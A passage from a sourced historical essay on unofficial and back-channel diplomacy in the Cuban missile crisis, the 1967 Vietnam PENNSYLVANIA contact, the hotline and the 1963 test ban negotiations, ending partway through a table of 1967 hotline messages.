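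Rusk sent Scali back. Scali met Feklisov at the Statler Hotel at about 7:30 that evening and told him that the highest authority saw "real possibilities" in the proposal and that the two countries' representatives at the United Nations could work it out. Feklisov asked several times whether Scali really spoke for the White House, then suggested that UN observers also watch American forces leave the southern United States. Scali had no instructions on that and would not discuss it.

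For twenty-five years most people assumed that the Kremlin had used Feklisov to float the idea. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Feklisov denied it and attributed the proposal to Scali, who was there and disagreed. Fursenko and Naftali (1995), in *Using KGB Documents*, checked the two stories against the files of the Russian foreign intelligence service. According to the cable Feklisov sent at the time, Scali was frightened and expected American air strikes and a landing in Cuba within forty-eight hours. Feklisov answered that the Soviet Union would at least occupy West Berlin. Scali then wondered aloud why Castro couldn't offer to remove the missiles in exchange for a guarantee against attack, and Feklisov remarked that the Cubans had already proposed something similar at the United Nations.

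Neither man's account is reliable on this point. Feklisov wrote in his memoirs that they did not discuss a settlement at lunch, but his own cable contradicts this. Russian Life (2012) reports that in old age he liked to say he had earned a decoration for the atomic bomb and for helping to avert the crisis, although he received it for obtaining atomic secrets. The early American accounts also got details wrong, attributing the promise about future weapons to Khrushchev instead of Castro. Fursenko and Naftali suspect that two anxious men seized on a formula that the UN secretary-general, U Thant, and others had been suggesting since 24 October.

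The files are clearer about Moscow. Feklisov had to explain in the cable who Scali was, which would have been unnecessary if the KGB had already regarded Scali as a route to the American government. He did not send the cable until about midnight in Washington. He later said that he had waited for the ambassador, Dobrynin, to sign it and that Dobrynin had refused. Dobrynin replied that a KGB cable did not need his signature. The cable reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. local time on Saturday. Deciphering took an hour, and the cable then sat for four hours in the office of the KGB chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, before he sent it to the foreign ministry. By then nearly twenty-two hours had passed since the lunch, and Khrushchev had already sent the letter about Turkey.

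After that letter, Washington sent Scali to complain to Feklisov that the Soviet government had changed its terms. Feklisov's report of the complaint reached the foreign ministry at 7 p.m. on Sunday, an hour after Khrushchev had publicly accepted a settlement. Fursenko and Naftali conclude that the meetings mattered little to the Kremlin.

In Washington, Scali's report made Khrushchev's vague letter look like a definite offer, and on 27 October President Kennedy formally accepted the terms that his advisers had read into it. Khrushchev then agreed to much the same terms, so the misreading may have done some good. It also did harm, because it led American officials to believe on 27 October that Khrushchev had gone back on a proposal that, as far as the KGB files show, he had never made. When Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin that evening, he mentioned Scali's conversation, apparently still believing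 it had been official.

### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin

President Kennedy tried to settle the crisis through his brother Robert rather than Scali. On the evening of Saturday 27 October he sent him to tell the Soviet ambassador that there could be no public bargain about the Jupiters, but that the president was determined to remove them once the crisis was over. By Bundy's count, nine men knew that Robert Kennedy would say this. The idea had come from Rusk, who took it from a cable by the American ambassador in Turkey.

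Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) opens with Robert Kennedy's warning that the military was pressing the president to return fire if the Cubans or Russians shot at American planes again. He said that if the United States had to bomb the bases, Soviet specialists might die, and the Soviet government would then strike back somewhere in Europe. The president wanted work on the missile bases to stop, and he would promise not to invade Cuba.

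Dobrynin asked about Turkey. Robert Kennedy replied that if this was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but the president needed four to five months to remove the missiles. He could say nothing publicly, Kennedy explained, because NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there and a unilateral announcement would split the alliance. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, insisted that this was a request, not an ultimatum, and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct line to the White House.

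For more than twenty years, Americans who had been in on the secret gave a different account. The National Security Archive has collected the versions. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, he tells Dobrynin that there can be no quid pro quo but adds that the Jupiter missiles will soon be gone anyway. Bundy and Rusk also maintained that there had been no deal. In 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, the president's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen confessed that he had edited *Thirteen Days*. Kennedy's diary had stated explicitly that the Jupiters were part of the settlement, and Sorensen had removed this because it was still secret.

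Soviet documents support the diary. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported to Moscow that on 30 October Robert Kennedy told him the president confirmed an "understanding" about the bases in Turkey but would not mention any connection with Cuba. Robert Kennedy also handed back a letter in which Khrushchev had raised the matter, and said he preferred to deal with it confidentially and orally.

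Rusk recalled that shortly after the planning meeting he telephoned Robert Kennedy to stress that Kennedy should present the withdrawal of the Jupiters only as information. Kennedy replied that Dobrynin was with him and that they had already talked. So even with excellent authority, Kennedy may have gone further than some of the people who sent him intended.

Robert Kennedy's message also changed in the retelling. In Khrushchev's memoirs, Kennedy warns that the American army might overthrow the president. According to Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy said only that some generals, and others, were "itching for a fight". Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood or deliberately misused the remark.

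The American Interest maintains that Khrushchev had decided to give in, and told the Soviet leadership so, before Dobrynin's cable arrived. The cable strengthened the decision and made Moscow hurry. The secret promise therefore probably did not persuade Khrushchev to back down, though it may have helped him defend the decision to his colleagues, as Sorensen said the president had hoped. The warning mattered more. President Kennedy told two military chiefs on 29 October that he had decided on Saturday night to begin air strikes the following Tuesday.

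Washington had other intermediaries. On 26 October it drafted a cable asking Brazil to have its ambassador in Havana approach Castro about the predicament the Soviet Union had put him in, according to Unredacted's *RFK Papers Unveil Original Draft Cable Showing Kennedy's Secret Approach to Castro* (2012). The next day Rusk arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, to have a proposal ready for U Thant. If the talks failed, Rusk would send word, and U Thant would propose that both sides remove their missiles from Turkey and Cuba. Rusk kept this secret for over twenty-five years. History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, which relies on tapes of the ExComm meetings, presents the arrangement as evidence that the president expected Khrushchev to insist on Turkey and was prepared to accept the trade publicly if he had to.

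### Pugwash in October 1962

British Pugwash says that links between American and Russian Pugwash scientists "provided an unofficial channel of communication between governments" during the crisis, but it names no messenger and cites no message.

Pugwash History's *Pugwash Role in Cuban Missile Crisis* (2009) prints two more detailed versions. Elon Salmon wrote in the *Financial Times* in 1989 that American scientists had used British colleagues in Pugwash to offer the Russians a trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general of Pugwash at the time, claimed much less in his 1972 history of the organisation. He wrote that he had called an emergency meeting of influential American and Soviet scientists and had been on the telephone to Washington and Moscow almost continuously for several days. The highest authorities in both countries quickly approved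 the meeting, which was to be held in London, but the crisis ended before it took place.

Rotblat's account is the stronger of the two, because he was there and it makes Pugwash look less important. He was arguing for the value of Pugwash as a channel, so if scientists had delivered the offer that ended the crisis, he had good reason to say so, unless he thought himself bound to secrecy. It is also unclear in Salmon's version on whose behalf the scientists were speaking. President Kennedy had refused on 22 October to offer such a trade in advance, and by 24 October anyone could read the idea in Lippmann's column. A scientist who mentioned it to a Soviet colleague might have been giving his honest opinion without telling Moscow anything new.

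Even Rotblat's more modest story lacks confirmation from either government. Approval from the highest authorities in Moscow within a few days would have been remarkable, because Soviet delegates normally travelled with written instructions from the Party. Records of the telephone calls, or a Party decision allowing the trip, would settle the matter. Pugwash History does not treat the two versions as incompatible and calls for research on them in both countries' archives.

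Contemporary letters do exist for Bertrand Russell, whose manifesto had led to the first Pugwash conference. *Your attention might well be directed to the burglars*, in the collection Dear Bertie, lists a telegram from Russell to Kennedy and a letter from Khrushchev to Russell, both dated 24 October, and a letter from Russell to Khrushchev two days later. The title comes from Kennedy's reply. In his letter, which he made public, Khrushchev proposed a summit, but none took place. Officials in Washington saw the proposal as both a serious bid for a meeting and propaganda, according to *Khrushchev Suggests Summit* on Realtime 1960s, a site that retells news of the period. Russell was in touch with both leaders during the crisis, but as a famous man writing open letters, which requires no network of scientists.

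The surviving correspondence of Pugwash's own officers is more ordinary. On 20 December Rotblat told Russell that Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn had cabled from Moscow. Aleksandr Topchiev, the main Soviet figure in Pugwash, was seriously ill, and Skobel'tsyn wanted to postpone a committee meeting planned for January. The letter appears in the Bertrand Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117633*. These papers show that the scientists could reach one another, but little more.

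### The Dartmouth Conference at Andover

Another unofficial Soviet-American group, the Dartmouth Conference, was meeting that week. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had started it after President Eisenhower asked him in 1959 to find out whether well-informed private citizens could talk more freely than diplomats. The Ford Foundation paid for the first meeting, at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) names the diplomat George Kennan and Walt Rostow among the Americans, so this group, like Pugwash, had members close to government.

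Cousins described the 1962 meeting in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH in 1986. The Russians had just arrived in Andover, Massachusetts, when Kennedy announced the blockade on television. The Americans offered to put them on the next plane home, but the group voted to go on. Over the following days, he said, the meeting became a minor clearing house, passing on a message from Khrushchev. Pope John XXIII asked the group to find out whether the two leaders would welcome a papal appeal for the Russians to withdraw their ships and the Americans to lift the blockade. Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy thanked the Pope but replied that the missiles were the issue, and that the United States would destroy them if they were not gone by six o'clock on Saturday.

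The timing in this account has problems. Cousins remembered Kennedy's Monday speech as taking place on a Sunday. He also recalled hearing of Khrushchev's retreat at about 5:30 in the afternoon, shortly before the deadline, although the Kremlin announced it on Sunday morning, Washington time. The most serious problem is that a deadline of Saturday at six is hard to reconcile with Robert Kennedy's request, made at 7:45 that evening, for an answer the next day. Cousins was speaking twenty-four years later and may have confused events from several days. The papal exchange could still have happened much as he described, but there is no sign that it changed what either leader did.

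Cousins's account of what followed is easier to believe. In an earlier recollection, which appears in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US-Soviet Understanding*, he said that the discussions at the meeting had led to his becoming an unofficial go-between for Khrushchev, the Pope and Kennedy. The Pope asked him to seek the release of Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviet authorities had held since the end of the war. In the Kremlin, Khrushchev told Cousins that Slipyj had collaborated with the Nazis and asked why he should release him. Cousins said it would be the decent thing to do. Dobrynin later telephoned to say that the archbishop was free and to ask where to deliver him.

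### Two Frenchmen and the road to Hanoi

Five years later, Pugwash acquaintances did carry a government's terms to an enemy, as the American diplomatic record confirms. According to British Pugwash, a 1967 Pugwash meeting attended by Henry Kissinger, then a consultant to the US government on the war, helped make this possible. Two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, then offered to help Kissinger bring the United States and North Vietnam into negotiations. Marcovich belonged to the French Pugwash circle, and Aubrac was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president. Officials code-named the contact PENNSYLVANIA.

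According to Brigham's *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*, Robert McNamara pushed the idea with Lyndon Johnson, who called it another blind alley but let it proceed as long as it did not embarrass the United States. The two men reached Hanoi on 24 July 1967. They told the North Vietnamese that the Americans would stop bombing in return for a private assurance that Hanoi would stop sending forces into key areas of South Vietnam. The Americans would then freeze their own troop numbers and talks could begin. Ho received them politely, and Pham Van Dong, the prime minister, discussed the terms. He would not negotiate under bombing, but he said the Americans did not have to announce a halt publicly. This concession would let Johnson stop the bombing without appearing to give in.

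On 17 and 18 August Kissinger gave the Frenchmen a new message in Paris. The United States would stop bombing if this would lead promptly to productive discussions and if the North Vietnamese would not take advantage of the pause. According to the State Department, the two men thought "if" sounded too conditional in the second clause. They were private citizens who knew how the offer would sound in Hanoi, and the department accepted the French phrase they proposed instead, which Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that".

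The Frenchmen then could not deliver the message in person. A footnote to *Memorandum for the Record* (Cooper, 1967) gives the dates. They applied for visas on 18 August, and Hanoi refused on the 21st. They reapplied the same day, and Hanoi refused again on the 31st. On 25 August they gave the message to Mai Van Bo, the North Vietnamese representative in Paris, and told him that the Americans would restrict their bombing for ten days. Kissinger had given them several points to add orally, including that recent attacks on North Vietnam's dikes had been accidental and that Washington could send a special representative to Vientiane, Moscow or Paris. Johnson's lunch with his advisers on 22 August also produced instructions for Chester Cooper to send a Norwegian diplomat named Algard to Hanoi with the same message.

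The bombing explains much of the refusal. Johnson approved an escalation on 18 August, the day the Frenchmen agreed on their wording with Kissinger. The weather cleared on the 20th, and four days of heavy raids followed. They included more than 200 sorties, a record for the war, on the day the two men were to leave Paris. Hanoi accused Johnson of using the offer as cover for an attack. Brigham argues that the raids ended the contact and strengthened the North Vietnamese leaders who opposed any talks. Johnson may have wanted to hit as many targets as he could before a pause. He later complained that the United States should not have held back because "two professors" were meeting.

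North Vietnam may not have been as close to serious talks as Brigham suggests, since its hard-liners were strong before August. But the timing of the raids would have discouraged even a willing government. According to British Pugwash, McNamara later said the channel had laid the foundation for the Paris negotiations, which opened within nine months. He had been the channel's chief sponsor and later joined Pugwash. The channel gave each government a fairly exact idea of the other's terms for starting talks, but neither acted on it in time.

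### Messengers with and without a mandate

A messenger has a mandate when a government has told him what to say and is prepared to stand by it. He may have a mandate from only one of the two governments, and they may disagree about whether he has one at all.

| Messenger | American mandate | Soviet or North Vietnamese mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Holeman, to Bolshakov, 23 October | Perhaps from Robert Kennedy; apparently none from the president | Bolshakov could only report what he heard |
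| Scali and Feklisov at lunch, 26 October | None | None, though Washington assumed one |
| Scali and Feklisov in the evening | Yes, from Rusk | None |
| Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, 27 October | Yes, from the president | Yes, to report and bring back an answer |
| Marcovich and Aubrac, August 1967 | Yes, for an agreed text | None; Hanoi refused them visas |

In 2017 the journalist Evan Thomas wrote in the *Washington Post* that "we may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia", meaning Robert Kennedy's. The American Interest replied that the record "offers more warnings than encouragement", and Usdin thinks the two governments settled the crisis in spite of the muddled messages. They disagree partly because they define a back channel differently. Thomas includes Robert Kennedy's whole effort, while The American Interest describes the meeting of 27 October as the front channel, because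 the president's chosen envoy spoke to the accredited ambassador, Dobrynin. The meeting had features of both. Dobrynin reported through his ministry in the normal way, but the attorney general was not a diplomat, and most of ExComm never learned what he had promised.

The private route had one clear advantage that evening: Kennedy could offer Khrushchev a concession that he would not put in writing or admit to his allies. This is a good argument for private diplomacy between people who can commit their governments, but a weak one for using journalists or scientists who can't. The unauthorised messages of 23 and 26 October confused matters more than they helped. Bolshakov's contacts may have encouraged Khrushchev to demand more, and Feklisov's lunch convinced the White House that it already knew Khrushchev's terms.

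Before acting on the proposal from Feklisov's lunch with Scali, nobody in Washington seems to have asked Dobrynin whether Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. The question would have been easy to ask, though the answer might not have been clear, because the embassy itself was unsure whether Feklisov or Scali had made the proposal. Feklisov did ask Scali whose message he was carrying.

Marcovich and Aubrac avoided this confusion because their text came from the State Department and everyone knew it. They added access to Hanoi and a sense of how a phrase would sound there, but they had no influence over the air force. Their access and judgment came from Aubrac's friendship with Ho and from long acquaintance, not from scientific knowledge.

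Rotblat's meeting in London would have fallen somewhere between these cases. If both governments really approved it, the scientists would have had permission to meet, but Rotblat does not say that anyone had told them what to offer.

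## Proposals that were ready before the crisis: the hotline agreement and the 1963 test ban

By the time of the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow had both received two proposals that began with private citizens: a direct line between the leaders, and sealed seismic stations to help police a ban on nuclear tests. The governments agreed on the direct line within eight months of the crisis. They also signed a test ban in the summer of 1963, but it did not use the stations.

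### A direct line between the leaders

In 1958 Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked on nuclear war policy for the Defense Department, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, first suggested to American officials a direct link with Moscow. Simon and Simon trace what became of the idea. In 1960 Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, who was then running for president, and both were interested. Dean Rusk, the new secretary of state, advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit in June 1961, but nobody brought it up there. A month later a crisis over Berlin led the State Department to reconsider the idea. Khrushchev let the Americans know privately that he was still interested, and in April 1962 they made a formal proposal. In June Soviet delegates in Geneva submitted a draft treaty that covered the link, but the negotiations then stalled.

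Both governments had asked for a hotline before there were missiles in Cuba. The crisis made them want one more, because their leaders had spent a week waiting hours for each other's letters. The United States put the proposal to the disarmament committee in Geneva again on 12 December 1962, and the two sides signed an agreement in June 1963. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*, this was the first exception to a long stalemate in Cold War arms control. The agreement was easy to make because neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

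The original proposal was for a telephone, but officials feared hasty or mistranslated words and chose a teletype, which prints messages sent by wire. Text also suited other purposes Simon and Simon describe, such as explaining an accident before the other side reacted to it, or discussing a dispute without the rhetoric leaders used in public. The drawback was that a message could now arrive faster than the embassies could find out what was happening. The governments replaced the telegraph cables with a satellite circuit after an agreement in 1971, and added the ability to send images in 1984.

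The hotline proposal was ready when leaders wanted it, and its route from its originators to the two leaders is fairly clear. But a standing expert network had little to do with it. Schelling was an expert, but he didn't need Soviet colleagues to come up with the idea, and an editor took it to Khrushchev. Schelling partly credited a thriller, *Red Alert*, with making governments aware of the need.

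### Earthquakes and inspections

The test ban was much harder to negotiate because the two sides had disagreed for years about how to detect cheating. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in principle in June 1957 but would not say how many it would allow, and formal talks on a ban opened in Geneva in October 1958.

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed only about underground tests. Both governments thought their own instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but a distant seismograph could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Alexander Akalovsky, a State Department official who took part in the talks, recalled in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) that Washington would not accept any plan that did not let inspectors visit the site of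 a suspicious reading. The Soviet government feared that the inspectors would spy.

American negotiators asked for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, as their chief, Arthur Dean, later explained. Soviet scientists had said their country had no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would mean twelve inspections. American scientists thought there were perhaps 100, which would mean twenty.

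A simplified calculation shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose a government hides one explosion among 60 unexplained tremors, and inspectors choose sites at random. With twelve visits, they have a one in five chance of finding the right site, and with three visits, one in twenty. If better instruments can show that 45 of the tremors were earthquakes, only 15 remain, and three visits again give a one in five chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites first, but it would still be true that the more tremors the instruments can identify, the fewer foreigners need to enter the country.

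### Black boxes

Three American and three Soviet scientists tried to use this trade-off at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. They signed a statement outlining a large system of unmanned seismic stations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962) describes how each station would record tremors on sealed equipment, which people soon called a black box. The host country would periodically deliver the boxes to an international authority, which would check them and analyse the records. The signatories hoped that the authority would then "need to request very few on-site inspections".

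Accounts differ about who first proposed the unmanned stations. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. Kennedy did too at first, but by December he was calling it a Soviet proposal that some Americans had discussed. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that American negotiators had once suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned posts and inspections. Henry Kissinger and Bertrand Russell disagreed about the scheme in the *New York Times*, and Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general of Pugwash, wrote to the editor that it was "a straightforward matter of checking records" (BRACERS, *Record Detail for 117635*). The conference probably did not invent the idea, but it added the signatures of scientists from both countries.

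Those signatures got Khrushchev's attention. Within about three weeks Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, asked the president whether he had noticed the suggestion. He offered to put two or three of the stations on Soviet territory, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and more near the borders. He wrote that very prominent American scientists had approved, so the scientists already agreed and the governments could move quickly. Khrushchev was telling Kennedy that he had adopted a proposal from a particular meeting. No comparable document links Pugwash to the ABM Treaty.

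But the scientists had proposed a large system, and Khrushchev was offering two or three stations. Kennedy replied on 8 October that the suggestions were interesting but that he interpreted them somewhat differently (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). His advisers wanted many more stations and a modest number of inspections. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Parliament in November that sealed instruments might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 November 1962 vol 667 cc1399-401*).

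In December Khrushchev named three locations for the stations. Kennedy objected that all of them lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where stations would help to detect tremors but do little to identify them. He wanted several near Kamchatka, in the far east, and several near Tashkent, in Central Asia, with observers visiting to check the equipment with portable seismometers. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the three. On 16 January William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, read the Soviet negotiators a list of suggestions for automatic stations inside the United States. He stressed that the list had no bearing on the number of inspections, which he called the key item (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*).

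A statement by six private scientists had therefore entered official negotiations in a little over four months. Kennedy nonetheless told Khrushchev that none of the Americans who had signed it represented the government, had discussed the matter with responsible officials, or was a seismologist. Soviet delegates travelled to Pugwash with instructions, so Khrushchev may have assumed that prominent Americans did too.

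### The number of inspections

The two governments then misunderstood each other about how many inspections Washington would accept. On 19 December Khrushchev offered two or three a year. He believed Dean had told Vasilii Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States might settle for between two and four. Kennedy wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean said the only number he had mentioned was between eight and ten. The Americans had previously insisted on twelve to twenty, so Kennedy thought eight to ten was a substantial concession, and he had hoped Moscow would make an equal one.

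Kuznetsov did not accept this. In February 1963, when Dean was no longer at the talks, Kuznetsov told the Geneva conference that Dean had been willing to accept three automatic stations and three inspections. Dean (1963) denied this in detail in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He wrote that Kuznetsov had asked in late October whether two or three of each would do, and that he had answered "emphatically no". They met again on 7 November with Akalovsky present. Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same numbers and reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections. Dean told him that "small" meant nearer eight to ten than two or three. Kuznetsov said there could then be no agreement.

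Dean also explained why two or three inspections would be too few. The United States would never want to use its last inspection, because it would then have none left for the rest of the year. Any decision to use the second would cause a long argument. Dean therefore thought that a quota of three would in practice allow only one inspection.

Dean was defending himself, but his account is specific, he had a witness, and he wrote that he had reported the conversation to the State Department at the time. His account also shows how the misunderstanding could have arisen, since "small" has no fixed meaning and "nearer to" eight or ten sounds like an opening bid. Dean had also gone beyond his government's position before. In July 1962 he said that international control posts might become unnecessary, and according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the administration quickly announced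 that this was not its policy. A Soviet diplomat could reasonably have taken such a remark as a hint of future American policy.

Scientists apparently also contributed to the confusion, through a conversation between Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the Geneva test ban talks. Each man could plausibly claim to know his government's thinking. Their conversation is much harder to confirm than Dean's role, because neither Dean's letter nor Kennedy's mentions it. If Wiesner did suggest a low number to Fedorov, Soviet leaders would have had two American sources for it and more reason to believe it.

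On 12 February 1963, Wiesner warned in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the government had no clear position on many important issues apart from the number of inspections. Anyone who described the American position informally that winter was therefore partly guessing.

In offering two or three inspections, however, Khrushchev was returning to an old offer. Kennedy recalled that the Soviet Union had indicated some time before that it might allow that many, and Dean wrote that it had rejected inspections altogether in November 1961 after previously accepting them. Khrushchev seems to have thought that the Americans had agreed in advance to accept his number. To him it looked as if he had made a difficult concession and Washington had then demanded more. "We have made a serious step in your direction," he told Kennedy on 7 January.

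Officials also caused this kind of misunderstanding on their own. Naftali and Zelikow write in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* that Khrushchev's September letter apparently rested on a misreading of something Robert Kennedy had said to Ambassador Dobrynin. Khrushchev wrote that he was pleased the president now seemed to accept a pause in underground tests, but the president's reply made clear that he did not accept the five-year pause Khrushchev had in mind. Both misunderstandings came from private conversations with no agreed text.

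By March, according to The Harvard Crimson, the Americans were asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was still offering three. Agreeing on five would not have settled their other disputes. The two sides disagreed about whether inspectors would have a right to visit or would need an invitation. Khrushchev also wanted to confine inspectors to earthquake zones, but Kennedy objected that a tremor in a place that rarely had earthquakes would be the most suspicious of all.

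### Norman Cousins's second visit

Norman Cousins, the editor who founded the Dartmouth meetings, visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and reported to Rusk afterwards. According to Rusk's note of their conversation, which the State Department has published, Cousins said he was going back and Rusk asked to see him before he left. The day before Cousins left in April 1963, Kennedy telephoned to stress that he genuinely wanted a treaty.

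Cousins went to Khrushchev's country retreat and found him angry and suspicious about the inspections. They talked for six hours. In the end, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev said he accepted Kennedy's explanation of "an honest misunderstanding", but that the next move was up to Kennedy. The American record confirms that Cousins made both trips, but the State Department's editors refer readers to Cousins's own book for what the two men said in April.

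If Cousins remembered the conversation correctly, he persuaded Khrushchev that nobody had set out to cheat him. He could do this because Kennedy had told him what to say and Khrushchev already knew him. He did not get Khrushchev to renew the offer of inspections on terms Washington could accept.

### Ten days in Moscow

On 10 June Kennedy announced that high-level talks on a test ban would take place in Moscow. They began on 15 July, when Khrushchev received Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain. Khrushchev told them he would permit no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. According to State Department records, Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point". He and Hailsham replied that their governments would prefer a complete ban but would accept, as a first step, one covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea,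 without inspections.

Harriman, Hailsham and Andrei Gromyko initialled the text at 7:15 p.m. on 25 July (Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban*), and the three foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders.

The negotiators could move quickly because they had little new to work out. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain had presented two drafts in Geneva, one for a complete ban with international verification and one for a partial ban without it. In October, before the missile crisis, Kennedy told Khrushchev that a partial treaty was within reach. In November a United Nations committee endorsed both approaches by 50 votes to 12, with 42 abstentions. Once the talks left out underground tests, the negotiators no longer had to agree on the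 number of inspections, the right to make them or the sites of the black boxes.

Khrushchev's objection to a partial ban by itself had been the obstacle. In September 1962 he wrote that he could not agree to one if the Americans meant to go on testing underground, because the Soviet Union would then have to continue its own tests in the atmosphere. He offered a partial treaty only with a pause of up to five years in underground tests, a condition he dropped ten months later.

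The Cuban crisis may be part of the reason. The State Department notes that in the letters that ended the crisis on 28 October, Kennedy proposed giving priority to a test ban. In December Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to settle this "far simpler question". But the crisis cannot explain everything, since the complete ban both men said they wanted had been growing less likely ever since. The Soviet Union had also been testing in the atmosphere when Khrushchev set his condition, and may have needed such tests less by the following summer. The case that a crisis made leaders accept an existing proposal is therefore weaker for the test ban than for the hotline.

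### What the scientists contributed

The black boxes contributed nothing to the treaty's text, because they addressed underground testing, which the treaty left out. They did more for the failed attempt at a complete ban, by giving Khrushchev a way to make an offer on underground tests in September 1962. He accepted inspections again three months later. It is hard to say how much of this change came from the London conference and how much from the aftermath of Cuba.

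Other scientists did more for the treaty that the governments signed. Experts acting for their governments on both sides had met in Geneva in 1958, as Track I work, to figure out how to detect tests. The National Security Archive has published American documents on the conference. Public concern about fallout was also important, and Kennedy gave fallout as the main reason to ban tests in the atmosphere first. The Federation of American Scientists, one of whose committees had suggested a test ban as early as 1954, had helped inform the public about it. These campaigners were addressing people in their own country and did not need a Soviet counterpart.

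Pugwash (1964) mentioned that its sub-committees had discussed the test ban, and said there was little doubt that its work on disarmament had inspired a Soviet proposal of 1962. Gromyko had told the United Nations that each superpower might keep a limited number of missiles during the first stage of disarmament. Bernard Feld, an American physicist, wrote to the *New York Times* that September that this sounded very much like the minimum deterrent that many Western supporters of arms control had been advocating. The two ideas are similar, but Gromyko did not say where he had found his, whereas Khrushchev did say where his idea came from when he wrote to Kennedy about the stations a week later.

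Khrushchev had warned in that letter that a partial ban would create an illusion, because governments would keep improving their weapons through underground tests. Underground testing continued, and so did the argument about how to verify a ban on it. The two governments had still not agreed on such a ban when American seismologists set up instruments around Semipalatinsk in 1986.

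## The hotline in the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973

The first message over the hotline, in August 1963, was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which tests every letter on an English keyboard. For almost four years the hotline carried little but tests. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* (2023) recounts that each side tested the line every hour, the Pentagon often with baseball scores and the Kremlin preferably with passages from Russian literature. A linguist who helped operate the first machine remembered one real message, the official American notice of President Kennedy's assassination. The State Department's Office of the Historian instead calls Alexei Kosygin's message to Lyndon Johnson on 5 June 1967 the first substantive one.

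Simon and Simon know of eleven episodes in the Cold War when either side used the hotline. Scholars have ready access only to the messages from the Six-Day War, so most of what they can say about a fast line between rival leaders is based on that one week.

### Three weeks without a message

On 12 May 1967 Soviet leaders falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Two days later Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president, evicted United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula. On 23 May Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as an act of war.

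Neither Johnson nor Kosygin used the hotline in the weeks before the war, although their governments were talking. Simon and Simon list fourteen direct contacts between American and Soviet officials from 18 May to 3 June, ten of them started by Americans. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged letters on 27 and 28 May through ordinary diplomatic channels. Kosygin warned that Soviet restraint might end if the Arab states suffered, and Johnson asked that they act in parallel to calm both sides. Dean Rusk sent Gromyko a similar appeal. Johnson and Rusk had received no answer when the war began.

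Historians disagree about what the Soviet leaders wanted. Traditionalists think they meant to keep the peace throughout. Revisionists think they set out to engineer a confrontation and to give the Arab states limited military help in it. Simon and Simon place each Soviet use of the link somewhere between these views but count the silence as evidence for the revisionists, because leaders working for peace should have used every channel they had. But Johnson did not use the link either, although he wanted to prevent the war. On 28 May he sent an urgent proposal by the ordinary route. Perhaps neither government yet thought of the hotline as a way to stop wars between other countries.

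### Nineteen messages and a copy

Once the fighting started, the two leaders sent each other nineteen messages in six days.

| Date | From Kosygin | From Johnson | Who began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 1 | 1 | Kosygin |
| 6 June | 2 | 2 | Kosygin, morning and evening |
| 7 June | 1 | 1 | Kosygin |
| 8 June | 2 | 3 | Kosygin about withdrawal; Johnson about the USS Liberty |
| 9 June | 0 | 0 | |
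| 10 June | 3 | 3 | Kosygin |
| Total | 9 | 10 | |

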